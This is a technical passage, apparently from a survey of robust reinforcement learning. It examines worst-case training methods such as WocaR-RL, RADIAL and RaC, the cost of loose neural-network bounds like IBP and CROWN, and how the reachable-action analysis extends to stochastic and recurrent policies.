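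$$G \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big] + \frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,T,$$

where $A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)$ is the worst-case value of action $a$ minus the worst-case value of the state, averaged over the states and actions of the unattacked policy. The first term corresponds to WocaR-RL's loss and the second to the SA penalty. Lowering only the first, they argue, leaves the second uncontrolled.

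The WocaR-RL term adds no information to this inequality. By a standard identity, which Andam and colleagues use elsewhere in their appendix, $\mathbb{E}[A_{\mathrm{wc}}]/(1-\gamma)$ equals $G$. The inequality is therefore $G \le -G + 2B$, which rearranges to $G \le B$, where $B$ is their bound for the SA regulariser alone.

Their bound for RADIAL is more informative. It has the form

$$G \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a_{\mathrm{adv}})\big] + \frac{2\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,T,$$

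where $A$ is the ordinary advantage and $a_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the action the attacker induces. The first term adds up the harm from induced actions in the states an unattacked agent visits. But an attacked agent drifts into other states, and the second term allows for that. Keeping the actions steady limits the drift, which is a good reason to add the SA penalty to RADIAL.

For WocaR-RL, the better argument comes from another of their theorems, which compares the worst-case return of an updated policy $\pi$ with that of the current policy $\pi_k$. With $K = 2\max|A_{\mathrm{wc}}|/(1-\gamma)^2$, the improvement is at least

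$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big] - K\,T - \gamma K\,U.$$

Here the states come from $\pi_k$, the actions from $\pi$, and the worst-case values are those of $\pi_k$. $U$ is the average difference in action probabilities between the two policies. An update is therefore certain to help if the new policy chooses actions with better worst-case values, the attacker can't shift those actions much, and the update is small.

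The WocaR-RL loss shows why the second condition matters. $L_{\mathrm{wst}}$ changes the intended action, which the policy takes in the true state, but an attacked agent takes whichever action in the set the attacker chooses. If the set is small, all its actions are close to the intended one, so improving that action improves them too. If the set is large, improving the intended action may make no difference, just as choosing a better place on the ledge doesn't help a robot that can drift 3 metres.

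Like the SA bound, these bounds are too loose to predict a return. They suggest that combining the losses is sensible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

Nakanishi and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the original tests of WocaR-RL did not cover continuous-control methods that learn from old data.

### A constraint in place of a fixed weight

All these methods need a weight for the robustness loss, which people usually find by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead maximise the ordinary return subject to a constraint on the worst-case return, an approach they call RaC (robustness as a constraint). A multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the weight, rising while the policy violates the constraint and falling once the policy meets it.

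RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial require that an attack lower the current return by at most a fraction $\eta$. None of them can measure the worst-case return directly, so they use the bounds above, with the largest reward or advantage in the latest data in place of the true maximum. They also omit the terms for the change between successive policies and rely on PPO's usual limit on the size of each update to keep that change small.

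| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination with a fixed weight | 4,613.6 | 1,150.7 | 4,444.1 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670.1 | 1,156.8 | 1,603.3 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,727.8 | 1,487.1 | 4,644.0 |
| RaC-SA | 4,801.8 | 1,073.8 | 3,865.9 |

A RaC method had the highest attacked return on every robot, though the best RaC method varied between robots. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d the lead was about 200 points, which is small compared with standard deviations that exceed 1,000 for RaC-Radial on Walker2d. The 336-point lead on Hopper is more impressive because the best fixed-weight score there was 1,151.

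RaC replaces one search for settings with a search for $\eta$. The reported RaC-SA agents used $\eta = 50\%$ on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. The choice can matter a great deal. Under the RS attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 with $\eta = 10\%$ and 4,680 with 20%.

The multiplier may also adapt less than intended. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1, a return of 100 and $\eta = 20\%$, the SA bound satisfies the constraint only if the average shift in action probabilities is below 0.001. Few policies are likely to be that steady, so $\lambda$ probably rises to its cap, which Andam and colleagues set between 0.05 and 1, and then acts as a fixed weight. A plot of $\lambda$ during training would show whether this happens.

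### Training on whole sets of actions

Set-based reinforcement learning, by Wendl and colleagues, shrinks the computed enclosure itself. At each step, the method encloses the reachable actions in a zonotope and executes the action at its centre. The usual policy gradient moves the centre towards actions with higher critic values, while a penalty on the logarithm of the zonotope's width pulls every other point towards the centre. Because of the logarithm, halving the width reduces the loss by the same amount whether the set is large or small.

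One version, SA-PC, penalises only the size of the action set. (Here "SA" stands for "set-based actor" and is unrelated to the SA regulariser.) The other, SA-SC, also passes the set through the critic and penalises the width of the resulting range of values. This takes some account of the actions' consequences, because a wide set of equally good actions adds little to this penalty. But the critic still estimates values assuming no attack, so SA-SC, like RADIAL, can fail to penalise an action that looks harmless but is the first step towards a trap.

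Wendl and colleagues evaluated their agents with guaranteed lower bounds on the reward instead of attacks. For tasks in which the reward depends on the distance to a target, they enclosed all states the perturbed system could reach and added up the lowest possible reward at each step. On small tasks such as balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor, they could verify set-trained agents at perturbations up to nine times larger than for the other agents. On the quadrotor, the set-trained agents also withstood perturbations larger than the 0.1 used in training.

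Agents trained on gradient attacks did better than ordinary agents under those attacks, but their guaranteed returns were no higher. Loose bounds may be part of the reason, as with the Pong agent trained with gradient search.

The guarantees don't yet extend to the robots in the 2022 and 2026 comparisons, because current tools can't enclose the motion of such complex simulated bodies. On Hopper, Wendl and colleagues had to test with random noise and an attack that maximises the change in the action instead. Set-based training improved the returns there too, but neither test is as demanding as the learned attacks that defeated policies trained with the worst-case loss alone.

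## What does over-approximating the set cost?

An over-approximation can contain false alarms, which are actions that no permitted observation triggers. Suppose that in the three-action example the worst-case values at the next state are 0 for "left", 10 for "stay" and 8 for "right", with a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The exact set contains "stay" and "right", so one worst-attack backup gives $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. IBP with the interval test also keeps "left", so the backup falls to $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1.0$.

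If "left" were worth 9, the minimum would still be 8 and the false alarm would cost nothing.

### The error over many steps

Let $Q^*$ be the exact worst-case Q-function and $\hat{A}(s)$ the computed superset. The false alarms in state $s$ lower the minimum by

$$d(s) = \min_{a \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)} Q^*(s,a) - \min_{a \in \hat{A}(s)} Q^*(s,a),$$

which is never negative. Let $\delta$ now stand for the largest such drop in any state.

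$Q^*$ is the fixed point of the exact operator $\mathcal{T}$, and $\hat{Q}$ is the fixed point of the operator $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ that uses the superset. Adding and subtracting $\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^*$ splits their difference in two:

$$Q^* - \hat{Q} = \big(\mathcal{T}Q^* - \hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^*\big) + \big(\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q^* - \hat{\mathcal{T}}\hat{Q}\big).$$

The left bracket applies two operators to the same function. It equals $\gamma$ times the average drop at the next state, so it is at most $\gamma\delta$. The right bracket applies the same operator to two functions, and the contraction property limits it to $\gamma$ times their largest difference. If $e$ is the largest value of $Q^* - \hat{Q}$, then $e \le \gamma\delta + \gamma e$, and therefore

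$$0 \;\le\; Q^* - \hat{Q} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 1$, the limit is 99. If the attack begins in the current state, that state can also add a drop, which raises the limit to $\delta/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

A loop with one state attains this limit. An agent can "work", for a reward of 1, or "idle", for a reward of 0, and either action leads back to the same state. The policy chooses "work" under every allowed perturbation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $Q^*$ is 100 for working and 99 for idling once, so wrongly including "idle" in the set lowers the minimum of $Q^*$ over the set by 1. But the backups then calculate values as if an attacker induced "idle" at every step. This makes $\hat{Q}$ 1 for working and 0 for idling, and both values are 99 too low.

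However, the limit is informative only if $\delta$ is below $1/\gamma$, or about 1, because with rewards between 0 and 1 no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Wrongly including an action that would end the episode usually lowers the minimum by far more than 1.

A sharper estimate follows the path that the imagined attacker would take. Suppose this attacker always induces the action in $\hat{A}(s)$ with the lowest $\hat{Q}$. Applying the split above at one step after another gives

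$$V(s_0) - \hat{V}(s_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[d(s_0) + \gamma\, d(s_1) + \gamma^2 d(s_2) + \dots\big],$$

where $V$ and $\hat{V}$ are the exact and computed worst-case values of a state. In the loop, the drop is 1 at every step and the sum is 100. If each step instead had a 1% chance of a drop of 1, the sum would be 1.

Even rare false alarms can greatly reduce a path's value, because the imagined attacker steers towards them. For the robot beside the drop, the false alarm at the edge has $d = 10$ and is one step away, so it reduces the path's value by $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

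### What the agent learns from values that are too low

A critic that underestimates every action in a state equally does little harm, because the policy responds to differences between the actions' values. An error matters when it changes those differences. In the loop, working is still valued 1 higher than idling, which is the correct difference. Andam and colleagues show that subtracting the state's own worst-case value from the worst-attack critic leaves the policy gradient unchanged, at least without PPO's clipping.

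Suppose a robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The first step on either route earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The fast route leads to a state whose true worst-case value is 10, but a false alarm there lowers the computed value to 0. The slow route leads to a state worth 6 with either set. The last two columns show the average of the ordinary value and the worst-case value.

| Route | Ordinary value | Worst case, exact set | Worst case, loose set | Average, exact set | Average, loose set |
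|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Slow | 7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

With the loose set, the agent takes the slow route and gives up 3 units of ordinary return to avoid a failure that no attacker could cause. It would take the fast route if the weight on the worst-case value were below about 0.36. An agent trained this way learns to avoid states where its network is hard to bound, which may not be the dangerous ones.

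Loose bounds can also affect the network's weights when training uses a regulariser computed from them. The regulariser penalises the true change in the output plus whatever the bounds add to it, and gradient steps can reduce either part. Training may therefore make the network easier to bound but less accurate on its task. This loss of accuracy is large in image classification, where training based on IBP severely restricts what a network can represent, according to Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*.

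The worst-attack critic doesn't exert this second kind of pressure. WocaR-RL holds the critic's values fixed while it updates the policy, so no gradient passes through the bounds that produced the set. False alarms affect the policy only by making the critic's values wrong.

### Schedules and weights

Bounds are least useful early in training, before anything has made the network easy to bound. At the full $\epsilon$, they might not exclude any actions, and the critic's target would then not depend on the agent's own policy. This is a good reason to increase $\epsilon$ gradually, as Liang and colleagues do.

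The weight of the worst-case value, $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$, rises more slowly still. In WocaR-DQN it stays at 0 for the first two million steps and then climbs to 0.5 over the remaining four million, which gives the worst-attack critic two million steps to learn before it influences the policy. If the DQN pseudocode is followed literally, its swapped terms make the policy's target depend only on that critic when the weight is 0, which is the opposite of the intended warm-up. The literal and intended versions agree when the weight is 0.5.

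Neither schedule removes false alarms from the final stage of training, when $\epsilon$ is back at its full size. A lower weight reduces the influence of false alarms and correct warnings equally.

Liang and colleagues trained WocaR-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with 40 values of the weight $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ between 0 and 1, and plotted ten of the agents. Agents with a higher return under attack had a lower return without one. With a weight near 0, the agent performed like one trained in the ordinary way, with a high return that collapsed under attack.

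They conclude that some weight always produces an agent that beats the other robust agents on both measures. The agents in their main results don't, because without an attack RADIAL-PPO earned more on Walker2d and PA-ATLA earned more on HalfCheetah, so the conclusion has to rest on other weights in the plot. They also used the same bounding method throughout, so the experiment can't show whether tighter sets would have allowed a better trade-off.

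### Lower returns without an attack

Robust agents often get lower returns than ordinary ones when nobody attacks them. The table shows average returns from Liang and colleagues' Atari tests with no attack.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | 34.0 | 1,308 | 45,527 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,245 | 44,638 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 33.1 | 1,178 | 44,675 |
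| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 31.2 | 1,220 | 44,156 |

WocaR-DQN lost 8% on Freeway, 7% on BankHeist and 3% on RoadRunner, though the RoadRunner gap is well within the variation between runs. On the simulated robots, WocaR-PPO earned 15% less than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, 7% less on Walker2d and 2% less on Ant, but 14% more on Hopper.

These losses combine the effect of loose bounds with the effect of robustness itself. A robot that keeps well away from a drop may have to walk farther, and a car that allows for a faulty distance sensor has to brake earlier. Both precautions would be sensible even with exact sets, and both reduce performance when there is no attack. Loose bounds also cause false alarms, which add precautions against things that can't happen. Comparing a robust agent with an ordinary one measures only the sum of the two effects.

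Comparing robust methods with each other doesn't separate the sources of lost return either. In Andam and colleagues' tests, adding the SA regulariser to the worst-case loss lowered the return without an attack by 880 on HalfCheetah, 171 on Hopper and 1,603 on Walker2d. Adding it to RADIAL raised that return by 1,218 on HalfCheetah and 1,474 on Walker2d, but lowered it by 610 on Hopper. Each figure describes a single selected agent, so some of the variation is probably luck, but it is hard to see a consistent reduction from regularisation in these results.

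Wendl and colleagues found a clearer case of caution in their set-based training. SA-PC, the version that penalises only the size of the action set, had the best guaranteed returns at large perturbations, but at small or zero perturbations it could do worse than ordinary training. A quadrotor trained with it, for example, climbed more slowly and reached its target later. Moving part of the penalty from the spread of actions to the spread of the critic's values recovered the performance at small perturbations and kept much of the robustness. That suggests SA-PC had suppressed some action changes that hardly affected the outcome. But the width of a zonotope also includes over-approximation error, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects either.

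A cleaner experiment would train two agents that differ only in the set their critic uses, one with exact sets and one with IBP. This is feasible for small controllers. In Julian and Kochenderfer's mountain-car tests, an exact query took about 70 microseconds, and at that speed two queries at each of a million training steps would add less than three minutes. (Larger perturbation balls would make the queries slower.)

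For an agent that is already trained, bracketing the minimum with bounds and search is a check that takes less compute. By the critic's estimates, false alarms in a state can lower the minimum by at most the width of the bracket. If the width is near zero in most states, and in the states an attacker would steer the agent towards, loose bounds are probably not the reason for a poor return.

### Do tighter bounds train better networks?

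Liang and colleagues suggest tighter relaxations to improve WocaR-RL, and the error formula supports this, since a smaller superset can't increase $\delta$. In image classification, though, the same idea fails in practice. Certified training minimises an upper limit on the loss over the perturbation ball, computed from network bounds. The aim is to maximise certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the bounds prove that no permitted perturbation leads to a wrong label.

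Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same digit classifier with several bounding methods at $\epsilon = 0.3$. They measured each method's tightness by how many images it could certify, over a range of $\epsilon$, on a network with ordinary training, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
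|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest method trained the best network. (hBox keeps exact linear functions until it meets an undecided ReLU, which it then replaces with an interval.)

A short theorem in the same work rules out tightness itself as the cause. With the best possible weights for a loose method, a strictly tighter method certifies every image that the loose one does, so the tighter method's own best result is at least as good. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, but training with hBox produced a worse network, so the training failed to find the good weights.

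Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons for the failure. One is that some methods give bounds that jump as the weights change. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, where the input $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and training adjusts $w$. For any $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN uses a lower line with slope 1 if $w$ is positive, which gives a lower bound of $w$, and slope 0 otherwise, which gives a lower bound of 1. As $w$ falls from 1 to 0, the bound falls towards 0, then jumps back to 1 when $w$ reaches 0. The gradient on one side of the jump contains no information about the bound on the other side. The bounds from CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox all have such jumps.

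The other reason is sensitivity, which means that with some methods the bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way, even over small changes in the weights. The loss then has more poor local minima where training can get stuck. Sensitivity is the more likely explanation for zonotopes, because their lines change smoothly with the weights.

If these explanations are right, smoothing the loss should make tight bounds useful. Balauca and colleagues replaced the loss with its average over small random changes to the weights. They proved that this removes the jumps and makes local minima shallower. In their experiments on one small network, noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$ did almost nothing, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed a bad minimum, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

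Smoothing the gradients reversed the ranking of IBP and CROWN. With ordinary gradients, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 91.23% and CROWN 90.04%. With smoothed gradients, IBP fell to 90.46% and CROWN rose to 91.88%. This is good evidence that the paradox comes from optimisation, but CROWN with smoothing beat IBP without it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Most work on image classification has continued to use IBP since then. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes it as the method of choice for training because it is easy to optimise, while tighter bounds are preferred for verification. It also cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions.

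The usual remedy for the restrictiveness of IBP is to weaken it. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) lists three methods that do so with smaller boxes or with attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, mixes the loss under a gradient attack with the loss computed from bounds:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) replaces the attack term with one that trains the network to imitate a teacher, and keeps the IBP term. A worst-attack critic could similarly mix the minimum over the over-approximation with the minimum over actions found by search. The mixture would often be closer to the true minimum, but it would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

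Accuracy on clean images depends heavily on how people set this trade-off. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) re-examined a benchmark whose designers had tuned every method with up to 250 evaluations. The tuning often favoured certified accuracy, which markedly reduced clean accuracy on some datasets. The natural returns of robust agents deserve the same suspicion because they also depend on the choice of $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ or the regulariser's weight.

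The paradox may not carry over to WocaR-RL. Jumps and sensitivity in a bound do harm when training follows the bound's gradient. The SA and RADIAL losses do this when they are computed from network bounds, so tighter bounds could make them harder to minimise. The worst-attack critic uses the bounds only to decide which actions belong to the set, so tighter bounds should give it more accurate targets but require more computation. It would therefore be reasonable to try IBP in the regulariser and a tighter method for the critic's set.

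There is little evidence on this from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of gradient search with network bounds don't isolate the effect of tightness, because the search underestimates how much the policy's output can change, while the bounds overestimate it. In Nakanishi and colleagues' soft actor-critic experiments, bounds tighter than IBP's didn't prevent the collapse.

### Caution in training and caution at test time

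A study by Venkatesh and colleagues from November 2026 comes closer to a direct test, although it concerns sets of states. They examined a defence that Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng published in 2024. The agent keeps a set $M$ of all the true states that are consistent with its observations and actions so far, and on receiving the observation $\tilde{s}$ it takes the action

$$\arg\max_a \; \min_{m \in M \cap B_\epsilon(\tilde{s})} Q(m,a).$$

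As in CARRL, the minimum is over the states the agent might be in, not the actions in $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$. But a set of states that is too large causes a similar error, because a single bad state can determine the minimum.

The defence uses this cautious rule both in the training target and to choose actions after training. To find out which use provides the protection, Venkatesh and colleagues introduced PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target), which collects data under attack with the cautious rule but learns from the ordinary Q-learning target. They then tested the Q-functions from both methods with the cautious rule and with the ordinary greedy rule.

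The main test used a five-by-five grid. The reward is −1 for each step, +10 for a gold cell and −10 for a bomb, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The result recorded for each of 500 random seeds was the lowest return across 21 learned attackers and a run without an attack.

| Training target | Rule at test time | Return without attack | Lowest of the 22 returns |
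|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Cautious | greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Cautious | cautious | −687 | −744 |
| Greedy (PB-GT) | greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Greedy (PB-GT) | cautious | −732 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule at test time. Switching to it from the greedy rule raised the lowest return on 90% of seeds for the Q-function trained with the cautious target, and on 76% for PB-GT. With the cautious rule in use, the cautious target raised the lowest return on 65% of seeds. Training on attacked data with an ordinary target did little by itself.

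The cautious rule performed very badly when there was no attacker. About 70% of those episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit because the agent wandered without reaching either the gold or the bomb. For the agent with the cautious target, the run without an attack was the worst of all 22 on 268 seeds. An average of 3.6 cells remained possible at each step, which is enough to make almost any move near the bomb look dangerous. The agent's Q-function was mostly sound, since acting greedily from the true cell gave a median return of 7. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that an error of one cell is too large for such a small map, but they haven't tested this on a larger one.

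They also built a continuous version of the grid, where they varied the size of the set. One agent considered every state within $\epsilon = 0.25$ of the observation. Another intersected that ball with a box of states predicted from its previous position and action. Both sets always contain the true state, but the second can be much smaller. The table gives average returns over ten seeds.

| Agent | No attack, cautious rule | No attack, greedy rule | Search attack | Learned attack |
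|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | | 4.1 | −20.8 | −18.1 |
| Cautious, box | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Cautious, whole ball | −0.6 | 0.6 | −26.0 | −28.2 |

With the larger set, the defended agent did worse than the undefended one, whether or not it was attacked. It also scored poorly when it acted greedily on the true state, which suggests that the larger set had damaged its learned values as well as its decisions. The agents with the larger and smaller sets each checked only nine points, so the one with the larger set also searched more coarsely, which may explain part of the difference between them.

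Loose action sets might do less damage to learning than the cautious target in Sun and Zheng's method. That target is not a contraction in general, so repeated backups may have no fixed point to converge to. The worst-attack operator always has a fixed point, and a loose set only lowers it.

On CartPole, by contrast, the cautious rule kept the maximum score of 500 without an attack. Applied to an ordinary DQN with no further training, it also kept 500 under random noise of up to 0.05, while the greedy rule averaged 291. Each decision took about 34 times as long. The protection weakened as the possible error grew. In a smaller test with errors in the pole's sensors, the lowest average score fell from 500 at $\epsilon = 0.05$ to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

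WocaR-RL avoids the test-time problem because its deployed agent does not take a minimum, so any excess caution must come from training. Venkatesh and colleagues found that the training target mattered less than the test-time rule, but they did not run WocaR-RL. Their finding may not apply to it, because WocaR-RL also trains the network to keep its actions steady.

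## What changes for random policies, policies with memory and other perturbations?

The reachable-action set is defined for a deterministic policy without memory and an attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ at every step. Under other conditions, the usual computation sometimes still gives a superset of the actions the attacker can induce, and sometimes misses some of them.

### Policies that choose at random

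If a policy samples its action, the attacker is choosing from a set of distributions,

$$D(s) = \{\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) : \tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)\},$$

and the most harmful choice at a single step gives the agent the value $\min_{p \in D(s)} \sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a)$. The Bellman equation of Zhang and colleagues covers this case, so repeated backups still converge to the worst-case value.

The lowest value among all actions with positive probability is also a valid lower bound, since an average can't be below its smallest term, but it is usually useless. A normal distribution can produce any action, so this set would include the whole action space whatever the policy had learned.

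Papers on continuous control therefore bound the mean of the policy's action distribution. If the covariance is fixed, the mean determines the whole distribution, and a box around the reachable means describes $D(s)$. The SA regulariser's penalty in each state is then the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that the attacker can cause. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Shifting the mean by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5 and changes the probability of any group of actions by at most 0.38.

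A box that bounds a policy's mean action doesn't bound the actions it samples. Suppose the attacker can't move the mean away from 0, and an action $a$ has the value $-a^2$. The box contains only 0, so the computed worst case is 0, but a policy that samples with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an average value of $-0.25$. The box is a valid over-approximation of the actions only if the deployed policy always takes the mean. Oikarinen and colleagues do the equivalent for discrete actions in their main tests, where policies that sampled during training take the most probable action. If a policy keeps sampling once deployed, we have to minimise the average value of its sampled actions over all the means in the box.

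Making a random policy deterministic at deployment can make it less robust to attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that some problems have a random policy that no deterministic policy matches in every state under attack. In a simple example with two states, "left" earns 1 in the first, "right" earns 1 in the second, and an attacker can swap their observations. A deterministic policy that reacts to the observation always earns 0. One that always goes left earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. A coin flip earns 0.5 on average in both, because it ignores the observation.

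### Probabilities have to add up to one

For discrete actions, Oikarinen and colleagues bound each action's probability separately. They compute the upper bound by applying the softmax to that action's highest possible score and the other actions' lowest possible scores. Each bound is correct, but different actions may not reach their bounds at the same observation.

Suppose the bounds put the probability of each of two actions between 0.4 and 0.7, and the good action is worth 10 and the bad one $-10$. Pairing 0.4 for the good action with 0.7 for the bad one gives a value of $4 - 7 = -3$, but this is impossible because the probabilities sum to 1.1. With 0.4 and 0.6 the value is $4 - 6 = -2$, and there may be no allowed perturbation that produces even that pair.

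Here the mistake only makes the bound too pessimistic. But if the actions are worth 20 and 10, the impossible pair of probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7, gives $8 + 7 = 15$, while 0.4 and 0.6 give 14, so the supposed lower bound is too high. A safe calculation gives every action its minimum probability, then adds the remaining probability to the lowest-valued actions first, up to their limits, until the total is 1.

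Densities have the same problem. If the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 can lie anywhere from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, the curve of the highest possible density at each action has an area of about 1.4 under it. RADIAL-PPO uses such limits for one sampled action at a time, inside a training loss, where the excess area does no harm.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy keeps a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that it updates after each observation. Earlier perturbations can change $h$, so bounding the outputs only over the ball around the current observation can miss reachable actions.

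Suppose a car brakes when its smoothed distance reading $h_t = \frac12 h_{t-1} + \frac12 o_t$ falls below 10 metres and accelerates otherwise, where $o_t$ is the latest reading. The true distance stays at 12 metres, $\epsilon = 2.5$, and $h$ starts at 12. One reading of 9.5 lowers $h$ to 10.75, so a check of the current ball finds only "accelerate". A second reading of 9.5 lowers $h$ to about 10.1 and a third to about 9.8, so the car brakes.

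The calculation therefore has to carry a set of memories forward. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard recursion. If $f$ is the memory update and $H_0$ contains only the initial memory, then

$$H_t = \{f(h,o) : h \in H_{t-1},\; o \in B_\epsilon(s_t)\}.$$

Bounding the policy over all of $H_{t-1}$ and $B_\epsilon(s_t)$ together gives a superset of the actions the policy can be induced to take at step $t$. Stacked frames are a simple case, where the bounds must let every frame in the stack vary.

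The recursion follows one sequence of true states, though, and an induced action may take the agent to a state outside it. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) instead bounds the environment's state and the agent's memory together over time, either with network bounding, which gives a superset of the reachable values, or exactly with a mixed-integer program. The framework allows uncertain environments, so we can include the sensor error in the environment's state.

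When a policy has memory, the set of actions it can be induced to take is not enough to compute worst-case values, even at a single step. Two observations can produce the same action but different next memories, and one of those memories may lead to a crash later. The backup therefore has to minimise over pairs of an action and a next memory, and the values must depend on both the state $s$ and the memory $h$.

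Bounds on memory also tend to loosen over time. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, a network with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 updates its memory by

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

The first inner term never exceeds the second, so the memory stays at 0. Interval bounds treat the two terms separately and allow the memory to reach 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. Linear bounds would halve this growth but not stop it. The mixed-integer program finds the exact answer but needs more variables for each step it covers. For episodes of unlimited length, Hosseini and colleagues look for a set of states and memories that contains the starting point and that no step can leave. They also prove that no algorithm can decide every question about episodes of unlimited length.

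Marzari and Marchesini show how many impossible memories, ones the agent could never have, a box can include. They fixed the current observation and measured how often memories led an agent on a small grid to choose an action that ends in a collision. On a 4-by-4 grid, 24% of memories drawn from the whole box led to such an action, compared with 1.4% of memories the agent could actually have. On a 16-by-16 grid, the figures were 4.9% and 0.8%.

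A classifier trained on memories recorded while the agent learns tells the two kinds of memory apart. A check with a million samples took about 0.02 seconds, while the exact method used for comparison took 18 minutes on an 8-by-8 grid and ran out of time on the largest grid. The result is an estimated share, not a superset. An attacker might also create memories that never arose in training, and the classifier could reject them.

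### Coordinates with different limits

Giving each coordinate its own limit $r_i(s)$ hardly changes the computation. IBP starts from the radii $r_i$ instead of $\epsilon$, and the last term of a linear bound becomes $\sum_i r_i |w_i|$. The result is still a guaranteed superset of the actions that can be induced. A single $\epsilon$ at least as large as every $r_i$ also gives a guaranteed superset, but that superset may be very loose.

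A policy can be much more sensitive to perturbations in some state coordinates than in others. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, a PPO agent for Hopper earned a return of about 3,548 without noise. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angle at every step left the return at 3,584, while adding the same amount to the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. For offsets of 0.2 and 0.3, the most sensitive coordinate was the torso's height. These offsets were constant, so an attack that varied the perturbation within the same bound could do more damage.

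### How large should $\epsilon$ be?

If a sensor has a guaranteed maximum error, that maximum is the natural choice for $\epsilon$. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so some of it can fall outside any finite ball. Walker2d produces 17,000 readings in 1,000 steps, and keeping the noise in all of them inside the ball with 95% probability requires an $\epsilon$ of about 4.7 standard deviations.

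Benchmark values of $\epsilon$ are a poor guide. In tests of one continuous-control method, Zhang and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 for Walker2d and 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm, even though they normalised the observations in both.

The November 2026 method in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* instead looks for the largest limits whose worst attack stays within a tolerated loss of discounted return, $\beta$. Solving that exactly is intractable, so the method approximates the loss near each state and gets the formula

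$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

Here $g_i$ measures how quickly a small shift in coordinate $i$ changes the value of the policy's actions. $M_i$ combines the curvature of that effect with a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour, and $\kappa$ is a single number that grows with $\beta$. Coordinates that barely affect the policy get wide limits.

The table shows the largest loss in discounted return that any of four attacks caused on HalfCheetah. The SA-PPO results are for the version trained with noisy gradient search.

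| Agent | Return without attack | Loss, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Loss, $\beta = 20$ | Loss, $\beta = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 421.5 | 253.5 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 102.0 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 8.8 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

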